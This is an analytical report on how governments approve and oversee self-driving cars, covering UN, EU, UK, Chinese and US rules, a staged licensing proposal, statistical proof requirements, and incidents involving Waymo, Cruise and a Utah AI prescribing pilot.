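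Suppose a child steps out from behind a van 15 meters ahead of a robot car moving at 50 km/h. The car reacts in 0.3 seconds, brakes at 7.5 m/s² and hits the child at about 20 km/h. A reference driver who brakes equally hard but takes a full second to react would hit the child at about 48 km/h, so the robot looks much better than the human. However, a careful driver might have slowed to 30 km/h beside the van and, even with the slower reaction, stopped in 13 meters. Starting the reference driver at the robot's own speed tests how well the robot responds to the child, but not whether it approached the van carefully, so the manufacturer should also compare how the two approach the van.

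A footnote in the EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles gives an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation for comparable transport services. At an average of 25 miles per hour, the 2025 US death rate comes to 2.75 deaths per 10 million hours, so the EU target is almost three times as strict. A fleet would need to drive 30 million hours without a death to show with 95 percent confidence, from road data alone, that it meets the target. At the same speed, that is 750 million miles, far more than Waymo has driven.

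### A safety case for yielding to pedestrians

A safety case divides a broad promise into claims that someone can check. For example, a manufacturer might claim that at marked crossings, on streets with a limit of 50 km/h or less, the car gives way whenever a competent and careful driver would. The table shows how the manufacturer might support that claim.

| Argument | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
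|---|---|---|
| The car detects people early enough | Detection distance by day, at night and in rain, including for children and wheelchair users | The tests may omit unusual clothing or postures |
| It recognizes who is about to cross | Comparison with the judgments of several good drivers | Drivers may use eye contact that the recordings miss |
| It responds to the pedestrian and not to a misleading cue | Swap tests, and runs with no other car braking | Nobody may have tested the cue it relies on |
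| It stops in time | Track tests on wet and dry roads, and simulation with a margin for error | Tires and brakes wear |
| It slows when it can't see well | Images with gradually added fog and glare | A sensor may fail in an untested way |
| It yields on real roads | 3,000 supervised encounters without a failure | The supervisor may have acted first, and 3,000 is a small number |

The claim has to specify the driving situation, because a high overall score can hide a complete failure to yield to pedestrians, as it did in Dagda and colleagues' experiment.

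The 3,000 encounters without a failure in the last row only rule out a failure rate above about 0.1 percent, by the same formula as for deaths. At that rate, 100 cars that each meet 20 such pedestrians a day would fail twice a day in total. Most failures would not injure anyone, since pedestrians usually wait or step back, but a careful driver fails much less often. To rule out more than one failure in 50 days, the company would need 300,000 encounters without a failure. Most of those would probably be simulated, so the accuracy of the simulated pedestrians would be the main doubt about the whole claim.

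For each doubt, the manufacturer can collect more evidence, narrow the claim, or accept the risk and monitor it. Narrowing the claim is often cheapest. For example, if detection is weak at night, the manufacturer can begin with daytime service.

The weakness of this approach is that the company seeking approval also writes the safety argument. After a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire in flight in 2006, killing 14 people, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that its safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was safe. An assessor should therefore try to disprove the company's claims, not just check that every required document has been supplied.

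The UN text also has gaps that make this harder. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of a British paper from September 2026, some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no specific provision for assessing them, and some assessment provisions have no matching requirement.

### Learned policies, training data and retraining

Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of automated vehicle safety, calls the UN approach technology neutral in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). The main duties are therefore the same whether engineers wrote the driving rules by hand or trained a network on human driving. These duties don't specify whom to record, how many emergencies the recordings need or what to do with demonstrations of speeding. A manufacturer has to address these matters only as far as its safety procedures and safety case depend on them.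 The draft GTR did include a statement on the use of artificial intelligence, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025) shows that carmakers and suppliers asked the negotiators to clarify it in December 2025.

The EU's AI Act sets quality requirements for the training data of high-risk AI, but it largely leaves cars to vehicle law. It only obliges the Commission to take those requirements into account when writing later vehicle rules.

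According to a UN working document summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, regulated safety systems don't learn while customers use them. If engineers retrain the network, they must treat the result as a new version, validate and assess it again, and then release it under UN Regulation No. 156, which covers software updates.

Officials disagree about how much outside checking each new version needs. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed that manufacturers set up an AI management system to control data, training, testing and changes. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, one advantage is that regulators would not have to approve every model update again. A company could then fix a dangerous fault quickly, but it would also decide whether its own update is safe, and a good procedure cannot guarantee that a particular network is good. Small fixes could reasonably follow a fast route if an independent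 tester first ran the new version on hidden scenarios.

The same month, Japan raised a different problem, that investigators may be unable to reproduce an end-to-end system's mistake or find its cause because the system is a single network. Japan proposed that the UN group first identify the issues, then discuss whether such systems need their own requirements, and only then amend the rules. Any binding requirements specific to end-to-end driving will therefore take some time. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the international motoring federation FIA, similarly describes the June rules as a beginning, not as definitive validation of the technology.

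### How the main national systems differ

The EU has had type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, and Regulation 2026/481 added an annex for automated valet parking. Under the EU rules, a parking system must meet both the general requirements and this annex, and the approval authority or its technical service checks both. Approval covers the vehicle, while member states still decide where it may operate and what their traffic laws require.

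The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 separates the roles more clearly. The government authorizes a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally, and a company must take responsibility for how it drives. If nobody in the car has to be ready to drive, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey. The person in a self-driving car is generally not liable for how it drives. The Act's safety principles must aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and a company commits a crime if it falsifies or withholds safety information.

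China's standard is mandatory and covers level 3 and level 4 cars, buses and trucks. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that a Chinese representative told the UN working party the standard builds on the draft GTR but is more detailed. For example, if the person in a level 3 car doesn't take over, the car must be able to change lanes and try to stop at the roadside. It may stop in its own lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. The car must turn on its hazard lights and let the person intervene, and it may not reactivate the system until someone has restarted the vehicle (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Specific rules like these are easier to test than a general duty to be safe, but they can't cover every situation.

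The United States has no national approval process for automated driving. NHTSA issues standards that manufacturers certify they have met, and it can order a recall if it finds a safety defect, even in a car that meets every standard. It voted for the GTR, but Sidley considers it almost certain that the country will not copy the text into its own regulations. US law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, and a duty to argue that no unreasonable risk remains does not meet either requirement. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and driverless operation, and is taking comments until July 31, 2027.

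Tesla self-certified that its Cybercab, which has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, met all applicable federal standards. It began commercial service with a small number of the cars in Austin, Texas, on September 3, 2026. NHTSA opened an audit query the same day, according to its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). The agency wants to see the process and data behind the certification, including how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that certain standards don't apply to such a car.

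The query concerns the Cybercab's certification, not how well its software drives, and does not mean that the vehicle is unsafe or breaks any standard. Many US standards assume a human driver, and NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* (2025) explains that the agency had already studied how 81 of them apply to new designs. The UN forum instead amended roughly 90 existing regulations to clarify how they apply to automated vehicles, including those without a driver's controls. In Europe, a manufacturer would have to settle such questions with an authority before selling the car, whereas passengers in Austin were already riding in the Cybercab when the audit began.

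Individual US states control licensing and traffic law. California's motor vehicle department issues three main permits: one for testing with a safety driver, one for testing without one, and one for public deployment. A company also needs permission from the state's utilities commission to carry paying passengers. The state can act quickly because it can suspend a permit without first proving a defect in the vehicle's design. It suspended Cruise's permits in October 2023, three weeks after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in Congress in February 2026, would replace the differing state rules with a clearer national framework and expand NHTSA's authority.

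Type approval protects more against faults that an expert can find beforehand, such as missing tests or a poor safety argument. It helps less with rare faults, because no authority can drive hundreds of millions of miles before deciding. Reporting and the power to stop a fleet matter more for rare faults, whichever system a country uses.

### A humanoid in the driver's seat

If a company used a humanoid robot to drive an ordinary car and deliver parcels, the robot would perform the whole driving task, as an automated driving system does. But the vehicle laws described above generally assume that the system is part of the car, while the robot is a separate machine that can leave it.

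The car is already approved for human drivers. Under Regulation No. 185, an authority approves a motor vehicle together with its driving system, so the humanoid's maker could not apply for approval of the robot alone. The carmaker, which may not know about the robot, has no reason to apply. Approving a driving system as a separate unit, which British officials considered in October 2026, would come close to solving this. Authorities already approve tires and lamps that way. GlobalAutoRegs lists advantages, such as avoiding repeated assessments for different vehicles, and problems, which include unclear legal responsibility and suppliers withholding information. According to the paper, systems would still be validated in vehicles. This would be essential for a humanoid, because its movements have different effects in different cars.

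Traffic law is a second obstacle. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which binds most European countries, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver and defines the driver as a person. An amendment in force since 2022 treats this requirement as met while the vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with technical regulations and national law. It defines such a system as a "vehicle system." An unapproved humanoid robot is neither a person nor a compliant vehicle system, so it probably could not legally drive on its own.

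It is also unclear whether a car driven by a robot would meet the British and Californian definitions. Under the UK Act, a car drives itself when "equipment of the vehicle" controls it, and a court would have to decide whether a robot sitting on the seat counts as equipment. California defines an autonomous vehicle as one with autonomous technology integrated into it. A company could argue that bolting the robot to the seat is integration, but it would then lose the advantage of a driver that can change cars.

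US federal law may be more flexible. It counts accessories and additions to a vehicle as motor vehicle equipment, so NHTSA might be able to treat the humanoid as equipment and order a recall if it proved defective. In 2016 the agency told Google that it would regard a self-driving system as the "driver" when interpreting certain vehicle standards, although this did not give the system a driver's license.

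The robot cannot get a license, because licensing laws are written for people and include requirements such as a minimum age. Letting a humanoid take the ordinary test would not solve the problem, because the examiner could not assume it has the human abilities that make a half-hour drive informative, and an update the next morning could change how it drives.

Machinery law would apply more readily to a general-purpose humanoid. The EU's new Machinery Regulation, which takes effect on January 20, 2027, excludes vehicles covered by type approval, but a humanoid is not one of them. The manufacturer must address risks such as the robot crushing someone's hand or falling on a bystander. An outside body must assess certain machines whose safety functions use self-evolving machine learning, although it is debatable whether this includes a network that stops learning before sale. Meeting these requirements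 would not show that the robot can judge a gap in traffic.

After a crash, the robot's maker, the carmaker and the company that sent the robot out could each blame another. Under new EU product liability rules, which treat software as a product, an injured person could make a claim over a defective robot placed on the market after December 9, 2026. But it is unclear who would have to report the crash to a vehicle regulator, or store the driving data if the car has no suitable recorder. The UN's reporting duties fall on a manufacturer with an approved system, and there may be no such manufacturer in this case.

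A company could keep a licensed person in the passenger seat with a second brake, like a driving instructor, but local law determines whether that person counts as the driver. If the company doesn't have permission for road trials, the safest legal choice is to test on private land closed to the public, such as a test track, where workplace and machinery rules still apply but most traffic law does not.

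## What training and proof should be required, stage by stage

The new laws require manufacturers to explain why their cars are safe, but they don't specify how much evidence is enough. Researchers, regulators and companies favor four answers: a driving test for machines, a safety case, a better crash record than human drivers have, and early release on the grounds that delay also leads to deaths.

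### A driving test for machines

Sivak and Schoettle (2015), in *Should We Require Licensing Tests and Graduated Licensing for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, argued that self-driving cars need a licensing test because their sensors, maps and software differ, so some will drive better than others, just as some people do. The test would have to cover skills that driving tests for people leave out, such as recognizing a downed power line or a flooded road, which anyone who can see can do but a computer may not. Eleven years later, Waymo had to recall software that could let its cars slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads, according to NHTSA. A World Economic Forum commentary (2018) adds that governments already test both cars and drivers, so a machine that is both should pass both kinds of test.

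The main objection to a short test is that it reveals much less about a machine than about a person. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tries to address this with a two-part test. The first part has 14 set scenarios, such as another car cutting in, which represent 71.5 percent of crashes in the chosen city conditions. The researchers grade the difficulty of each cut-in by how hard the car must brake compared with human drivers in the same situation. They run every case three times, and one collision in any scenario fails the car.

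The second part tests the car in unscripted simulated traffic. Dangerous events are rare in ordinary traffic, so the simulator makes them more frequent and corrects for this when counting crashes. If it makes aggressive cut-ins 100 times as common, each resulting crash counts as one hundredth of a crash. Liu and colleagues used both parts to test Autoware, a free driving program. It failed at least six of the 14 scenarios and crashed about once every 330 miles in the simulated traffic, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver.

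This is a much better test than half an hour with an examiner, but it has gaps. A car that collides in one run out of five would still pass three runs of the same case about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). Because only collisions count, a car could also pass the test after driving past a stopped school bus, as long as it hit nobody. Sivak and Schoettle raised the related and still unsolved problem of whether a car should pass the test by obeying the law strictly or by driving as people do, for instance when merging into speeding traffic.

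### A safety case, or a better record than people

The negotiators of the UN rules chose the safety case. The best argument for it is that it can cover things a driving test can't, such as the choice of training data, the accuracy of the simulator and how the company will respond to faults it discovers. The objection is that the company writes it, and even an honest company can only address dangers it has thought of. Waymo evaluates every release before using it, yet one release in 2025 made its cars drive past stopped school buses.

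Waymo and its defenders rely on crash records because these include every injury, whether or not an engineer foresaw the cause. But a company can build such a record only by letting its cars drive alone, so the record cannot be a condition for the first driverless trip.

Comparisons with human drivers depend on which human the company chooses. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near her school. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's statement that the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6, and that, according to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. This is good evidence that the car reacted quickly, but it doesn't show that 17 miles per hour was a suitable speed on a street with other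 children, a crossing guard and several double-parked cars. NHTSA is investigating how the car was meant to behave there.

### Early release

In *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report for RAND, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves argued that releasing cars when they are only 10 percent safer than the average driver would probably save more lives over time than waiting until they are nearly perfect. Elon Musk complains that federal regulation impedes innovation. Henry Liu, who led the Michigan study, replied in Fortune (2024) that a basic test should be easy for any company confident enough to release its cars widely, and that passing it would reduce resistance from cities.

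The argument that releasing self-driving cars sooner saves lives is strong if the cars are safer than human drivers. Suppose a fleet would drive a billion miles a year. At the 2025 US death rate, human drivers would have 11 deaths over that distance and a fleet 10 percent safer would have 9.9, so each year of delay would mean 1.1 more deaths. If the fleet is actually 50 percent more dangerous than human drivers, releasing it would add 5.5 deaths a year. If these are the only two possibilities, the chance that the fleet is safer must exceed 83 percent (5.5 / 6.6) for release to save lives on average.

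Kalra and Groves also expected cars to improve faster once they were on the road. A few dozen cars in one district can reveal many faults without driving a billion miles a year, and they put far fewer people at risk than a whole fleet would. The harm caused by delay is therefore a better argument for starting small and early than for releasing the whole fleet.

### What graduated licensing has done for young drivers

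Many countries already license new human drivers in stages. Under graduated licensing, a learner first drives with a supervisor, then passes a road test and drives alone with restrictions, and finally gets a full license. According to Weast's IIHS overview, *Teenagers*, the restrictions typically cover night driving and teenage passengers, and every US state now has some version of the system.

Graduated licensing reduces crashes among young drivers. Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling (2022), in *Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers*, reviewed 34 studies, all of which found fewer crashes. Among 16-year-olds, crashes fell by a median of 15.5 percent in the first year and injury crashes by 21 percent. The studies are old, because the review's search ended in 2009. Another review, *Interventions to Prevent Unintentional Injuries Among Adolescents*,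 combined five studies and found 19 percent fewer road accidents, but rated the evidence as low quality.

The reason graduated licensing works is less clear. The 15.5 percent reduction is in crashes per 16-year-old, including those who don't drive, so part of it may come from keeping 16-year-olds off the road. *Graduated licensing laws and fatal crashes of teenage drivers* links lower fatal crash rates to later licensing and strong limits on night driving and passengers, but finds no separate benefit from requiring more hours of practice.

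*Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers* (Walshe, Romer and colleagues, 2022), a study of more than 120,000 new drivers in Ohio, suggests that training and tests matter too. Ohio requires professional lessons and 50 hours of practice only for applicants under 18. Drivers licensed at 16 had 27 percent fewer crashes in their first two months than those licensed at 18, after adjustment for neighborhood income and test results. The two groups may differ in other ways, such as how much they drive. Each failed road test before licensing was associated with an 11 percent higher crash rate in those months, so road test results give some indication of how a person will drive later.

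Some of the reasons for graduated licensing apply to a robot and others don't:

| Reason for the steps | Does it apply to a robot? |
|---|---|
| Teenagers become more mature | No. Waiting does not improve a fixed policy |
| Easy driving prepares a person for hard driving | Partly, and only after retraining |
| Restrictions limit the harm a beginner can do | Yes |
| Early driving shows others how good the driver is | Yes, and the results apply to every car with the same software |

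Sivak and Schoettle reject the second reason. They argue that a car either has the hardware and software for night driving or it doesn't, and that driving by day won't supply them. They are right about sensors, but their view is too strict for a learned policy, because daytime recordings of cyclists may help a retrained network predict what cyclists do at night. They do accept restricted licenses for a car whose maker excludes conditions such as night and snow. The car would get a full license only after an update and another test. A robot should have to supply new evidence to earn wider permission, unlike a teenager, who can earn it partly by getting older.

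### A permission in seven stages

The four positions are more compatible than the debate suggests. A driving test can screen out bad policies early, a safety case can set out why the tests are relevant, and a crash record can accumulate once a few cars drive alone. The following sequence is a proposal, and no country requires all of it.

| Stage | Evidence | Who checks it | What sends the robot back |
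|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Training data | Who drove, where and in what conditions; counts of rare situations; treatment of illegal driving | An outside auditor, who picks recordings to inspect | Unexplained gaps, or recordings that nobody can trace |
| 2. Knowledge | Questions on signs, right of way, rule conflicts and the vehicle's limits | The licensing authority, with unpublished questions | Any error on a rule that protects life |
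| 3. Simulation | Hidden scenarios, unscripted traffic, and proof that the simulator matches reality | An independent tester | A collision that a careful driver would have avoided |
| 4. Closed track | Braking, swerving, sensor failures and behavior after a crash, on wet and dry surfaces | A technical service | A failed maneuver, or a result the simulator got wrong |
| 5. Supervised road driving | A set distance without a serious intervention | The authority, from complete logs and random samples | More serious interventions than the plan allows |
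| 6. Limited driving alone | Crashes, near misses, violations and remote help for a small fleet in one area | The authority, with power to suspend | A serious failure, a repeated violation or a misleading report |
| 7. Wider conditions | Stages 1 to 6 again for whatever is new, such as snow or freeways | The same bodies | A failure in the new conditions, which returns the car to the old ones |

A robot that fails a test should go back to the stage where the fault arose, not just repeat the test. If it fails to detect a child on the track because the recordings contain too few children, more track testing won't help, and the team has to return to the training data.

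The knowledge test is worth including because it takes little effort to give and a bad score reveals a gap in knowledge, though a good score is only weak evidence of driving ability. If the policy can't answer questions, the tester can show scenes to the software that checks its maneuvers and see which rules it applies.

Many details in the table are judgments that no calculation determines, such as how many recordings of children are enough, which rules protect life and how large the first fleet may be. An authority should publish these choices with its reasons, so that people can argue about them before a crash happens.

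### Sizing the supervised road stage

Suppose the authority wants to be 95 percent confident that the car needs fewer than one serious intervention per 100,000 kilometers. An intervention is serious if a replay of the log in simulation shows that the car would otherwise have crashed or forced someone else to swerve or brake hard. By the failure-free formula used earlier for deaths, the car must drive:

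n = 3.00 / r = 3.00 × 100,000 = 300,000 km

Twenty cars that each drive 300 kilometers a day would need 50 days to cover 300,000 kilometers. That distance is calculated, but the confidence level, the limit of one per 100,000 kilometers and the definition of "serious" are judgments.

That limit is less strict than it may sound. By Waymo's baseline, human drivers have about one injury crash every 430,000 kilometers in the cities where Waymo operates. A car that needs a serious intervention every 100,000 kilometers would match them only if at least three-quarters of those incidents would have ended without an injury. Passing this stage could therefore justify a small fleet at low speeds, but not a general release.

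Requiring zero interventions also rejects many good cars. A car that truly needs help once in a million kilometers has a 26 percent chance of failing the test. If the plan allows one serious intervention, the required test distance rises to about 474,000 kilometers, but this car's chance of failing falls to 8 percent.

The authority has to set the test plan in advance. If the team may restart the count after every failure, a car that needs help once every 100,000 kilometers will eventually drive 300,000 kilometers without help, after an average of 1.9 million kilometers in total. The result is also weaker if supervisors miss errors. If they catch only 80 percent of serious errors, a clean run of 300,000 kilometers shows only that the car makes fewer than one serious error per 80,000 kilometers.

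The supervisors should therefore pass a test as well. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, in *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, put eight Dutch driving assessors in a car that appeared to drive itself in traffic jams but had a hidden driver. The assessors kept watching the traffic even when they didn't have to. The researchers conclude that examiners should judge whether a person anticipates trouble, as well as how they respond to a request to take over.

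The same formula gives a rough target for the first fleet without supervisors. Fifty cars, each driving 200 kilometers a day, would need about four months, or 1.3 million kilometers, without an injury crash to show that their rate of such crashes is below Waymo's human baseline. One injury crash, whoever caused it, would raise the required distance to about 2 million kilometers.

### When an update makes a new driver

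Waymo's school-bus violations show how an update can introduce dangerous behavior. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that Waymo's cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The software release of August 20, 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, some cars stopping for a school bus calculated that they were blocking it and drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

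The first known case was on September 22. Waymo found the cause in October and installed a fix in all 3,067 affected cars between November 5 and 17. By then, police had issued 12 citations for the behavior. Nobody was hit. Waymo decided on a formal recall on December 2, when every affected car already had the new software.

The size of a change in the software is therefore a poor guide to whether the car has become a new driver. An authority could treat every release as new, but if each one had to repeat 50 days of supervised driving, urgent fixes would arrive too late. A more practical rule would match the tests to what changed:

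1. For every release, an independent tester runs the old and new versions through the same hidden scenarios. A person reviews each scene in which the old version waits and the new one goes.
2. If engineers have retrained the driving network or changed how it predicts other road users, the new version also drives with supervisors, then in a small part of the fleet.
3. If the sensors, brakes or type of vehicle have changed, the track tests start again.
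4. If the company wants to drive in new conditions, it has to supply evidence for them at every stage.

An urgent fix that only makes the car wait longer could go out after the first step. Comparing versions is practical on a large scale. If a new fault appears in one of every 1,000 encounters with a school bus, 3,000 varied simulations have a 95 percent chance of revealing it, provided that the simulations include school buses and that the buses behave realistically.

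A fix needs its own proof that it works. Austin's school district had counted 23 violations by late January 2026, and a spokesperson told Blad that they had continued after the recall. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents it knew of happened after Waymo had finished installing it. Waymo says in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that it has made significant improvements and has had no citations since March. That is encouraging, but a violation that no camera or police officer recorded would not have led to a citation.

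### Remote helpers are part of the driver

One of the later violations had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus on January 12, 2026. The car prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No," and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so Waymo might not have compared badly with local drivers. Investigators have not yet determined the probable cause.

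The software stopped correctly, but a remote assistant then gave it permission to break the law. A test of the software alone would have missed this, so an authority should test the car and its remote staff together. It could send assistants recorded scenes with known answers at random times during a normal shift, and measure how accurately and quickly they respond. Even 99.5 percent accuracy would mean five wrong answers in every 1,000 questions about school buses.

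The car should also treat some answers more cautiously than others. If it has detected flashing red lights, it could require a second person to confirm a remote operator's "No," because driving on could kill a child and waiting delays the trip by only a minute or two. The company should also report how many questions the car asks per 1,000 kilometers, because a car that seldom crashes but often asks for help has not shown that it can drive alone.

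### Incident reports and the loss of permission

Cruise lost its permission because of what its car did and what the company failed to report. On October 2, 2023, a human-driven vehicle hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car stopped but did not detect that she was underneath. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

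The track stage should include a test with a dummy under the car to check that the car stays where it is. Pulling over after a crash is normally sensible, and under the UN rules a car should reach a safe stop, but in this case pulling over made things worse.

According to the suspension order from the California DMV (2023), the state's motor vehicle department, Cruise met with officials the next day and showed them a video that ended at the first stop. The officials learned of the dragging from another agency and received the rest of the video on October 13. They suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. The suspension had no fixed end date, but Cruise could apply to have the permits back once it had corrected the faults. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, according to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), so the state in effect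 moved it from driving alone back to supervised driving.

Cruise also left the dragging out of its written reports to NHTSA. According to the Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, employees tried to show the agency the full video in a call, but the part showing the dragging did not play. They sent the video later that day but did not correct the written account, even in another report ten days after the crash. Cruise accepted a $500,000 fine and had to set up a safety compliance program. Waymo, by contrast, told NHTSA about the child in Santa Monica on the day of the crash and filed its formal report five days later.

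An authority should therefore automatically receive the complete recording, from well before the first error until the car has stopped for the last time and help has arrived. A misleading report should be enough to suspend a permit even if the driving fault was small, because most of the other evidence also comes from the company.

Permission to drive alone can be withdrawn in part. NHTSA reported that Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a fix for cars that could enter closed freeway construction zones. Waymo also tightened its weather limits after the problem with flooded roads. Austin's school district similarly asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when school buses run. That would have been a reasonable condition until Waymo could show that its fix worked, because it would have removed most of the danger while letting the cars drive the rest of the day.

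### How Utah loosens supervision of an AI prescriber

There is a recent example of staged permission in medicine. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, an October 2026 article in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a system from the company Nolla Health that prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400 patients, a physician reviews the decisions afterward, and after that a physician checks a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

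The numbers 100 and 500 are judgments and statistically weak. After 100 patients without a serious error, the true error rate could still be 3 percent, and after 500 it could be 0.6 percent. Those error rates may be acceptable for a skin cream, which a patient can usually stop using if it causes irritation, but they would be far too high for a car that meets hundreds of pedestrians a day.

A physician can take as long as needed to review a prescription and stop a bad one before it reaches the patient. Nobody can approve each steering movement in advance, so a self-driving car needs more proof from simulation and track tests before its first drive on a public road.

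The weekly sample would also work well for driving. Utah's plan reduces review as the system gains experience but never ends it. If an authority picked its own random sample of a robot fleet's drives every week, it could find violations that neither the police nor a bus camera had recorded.
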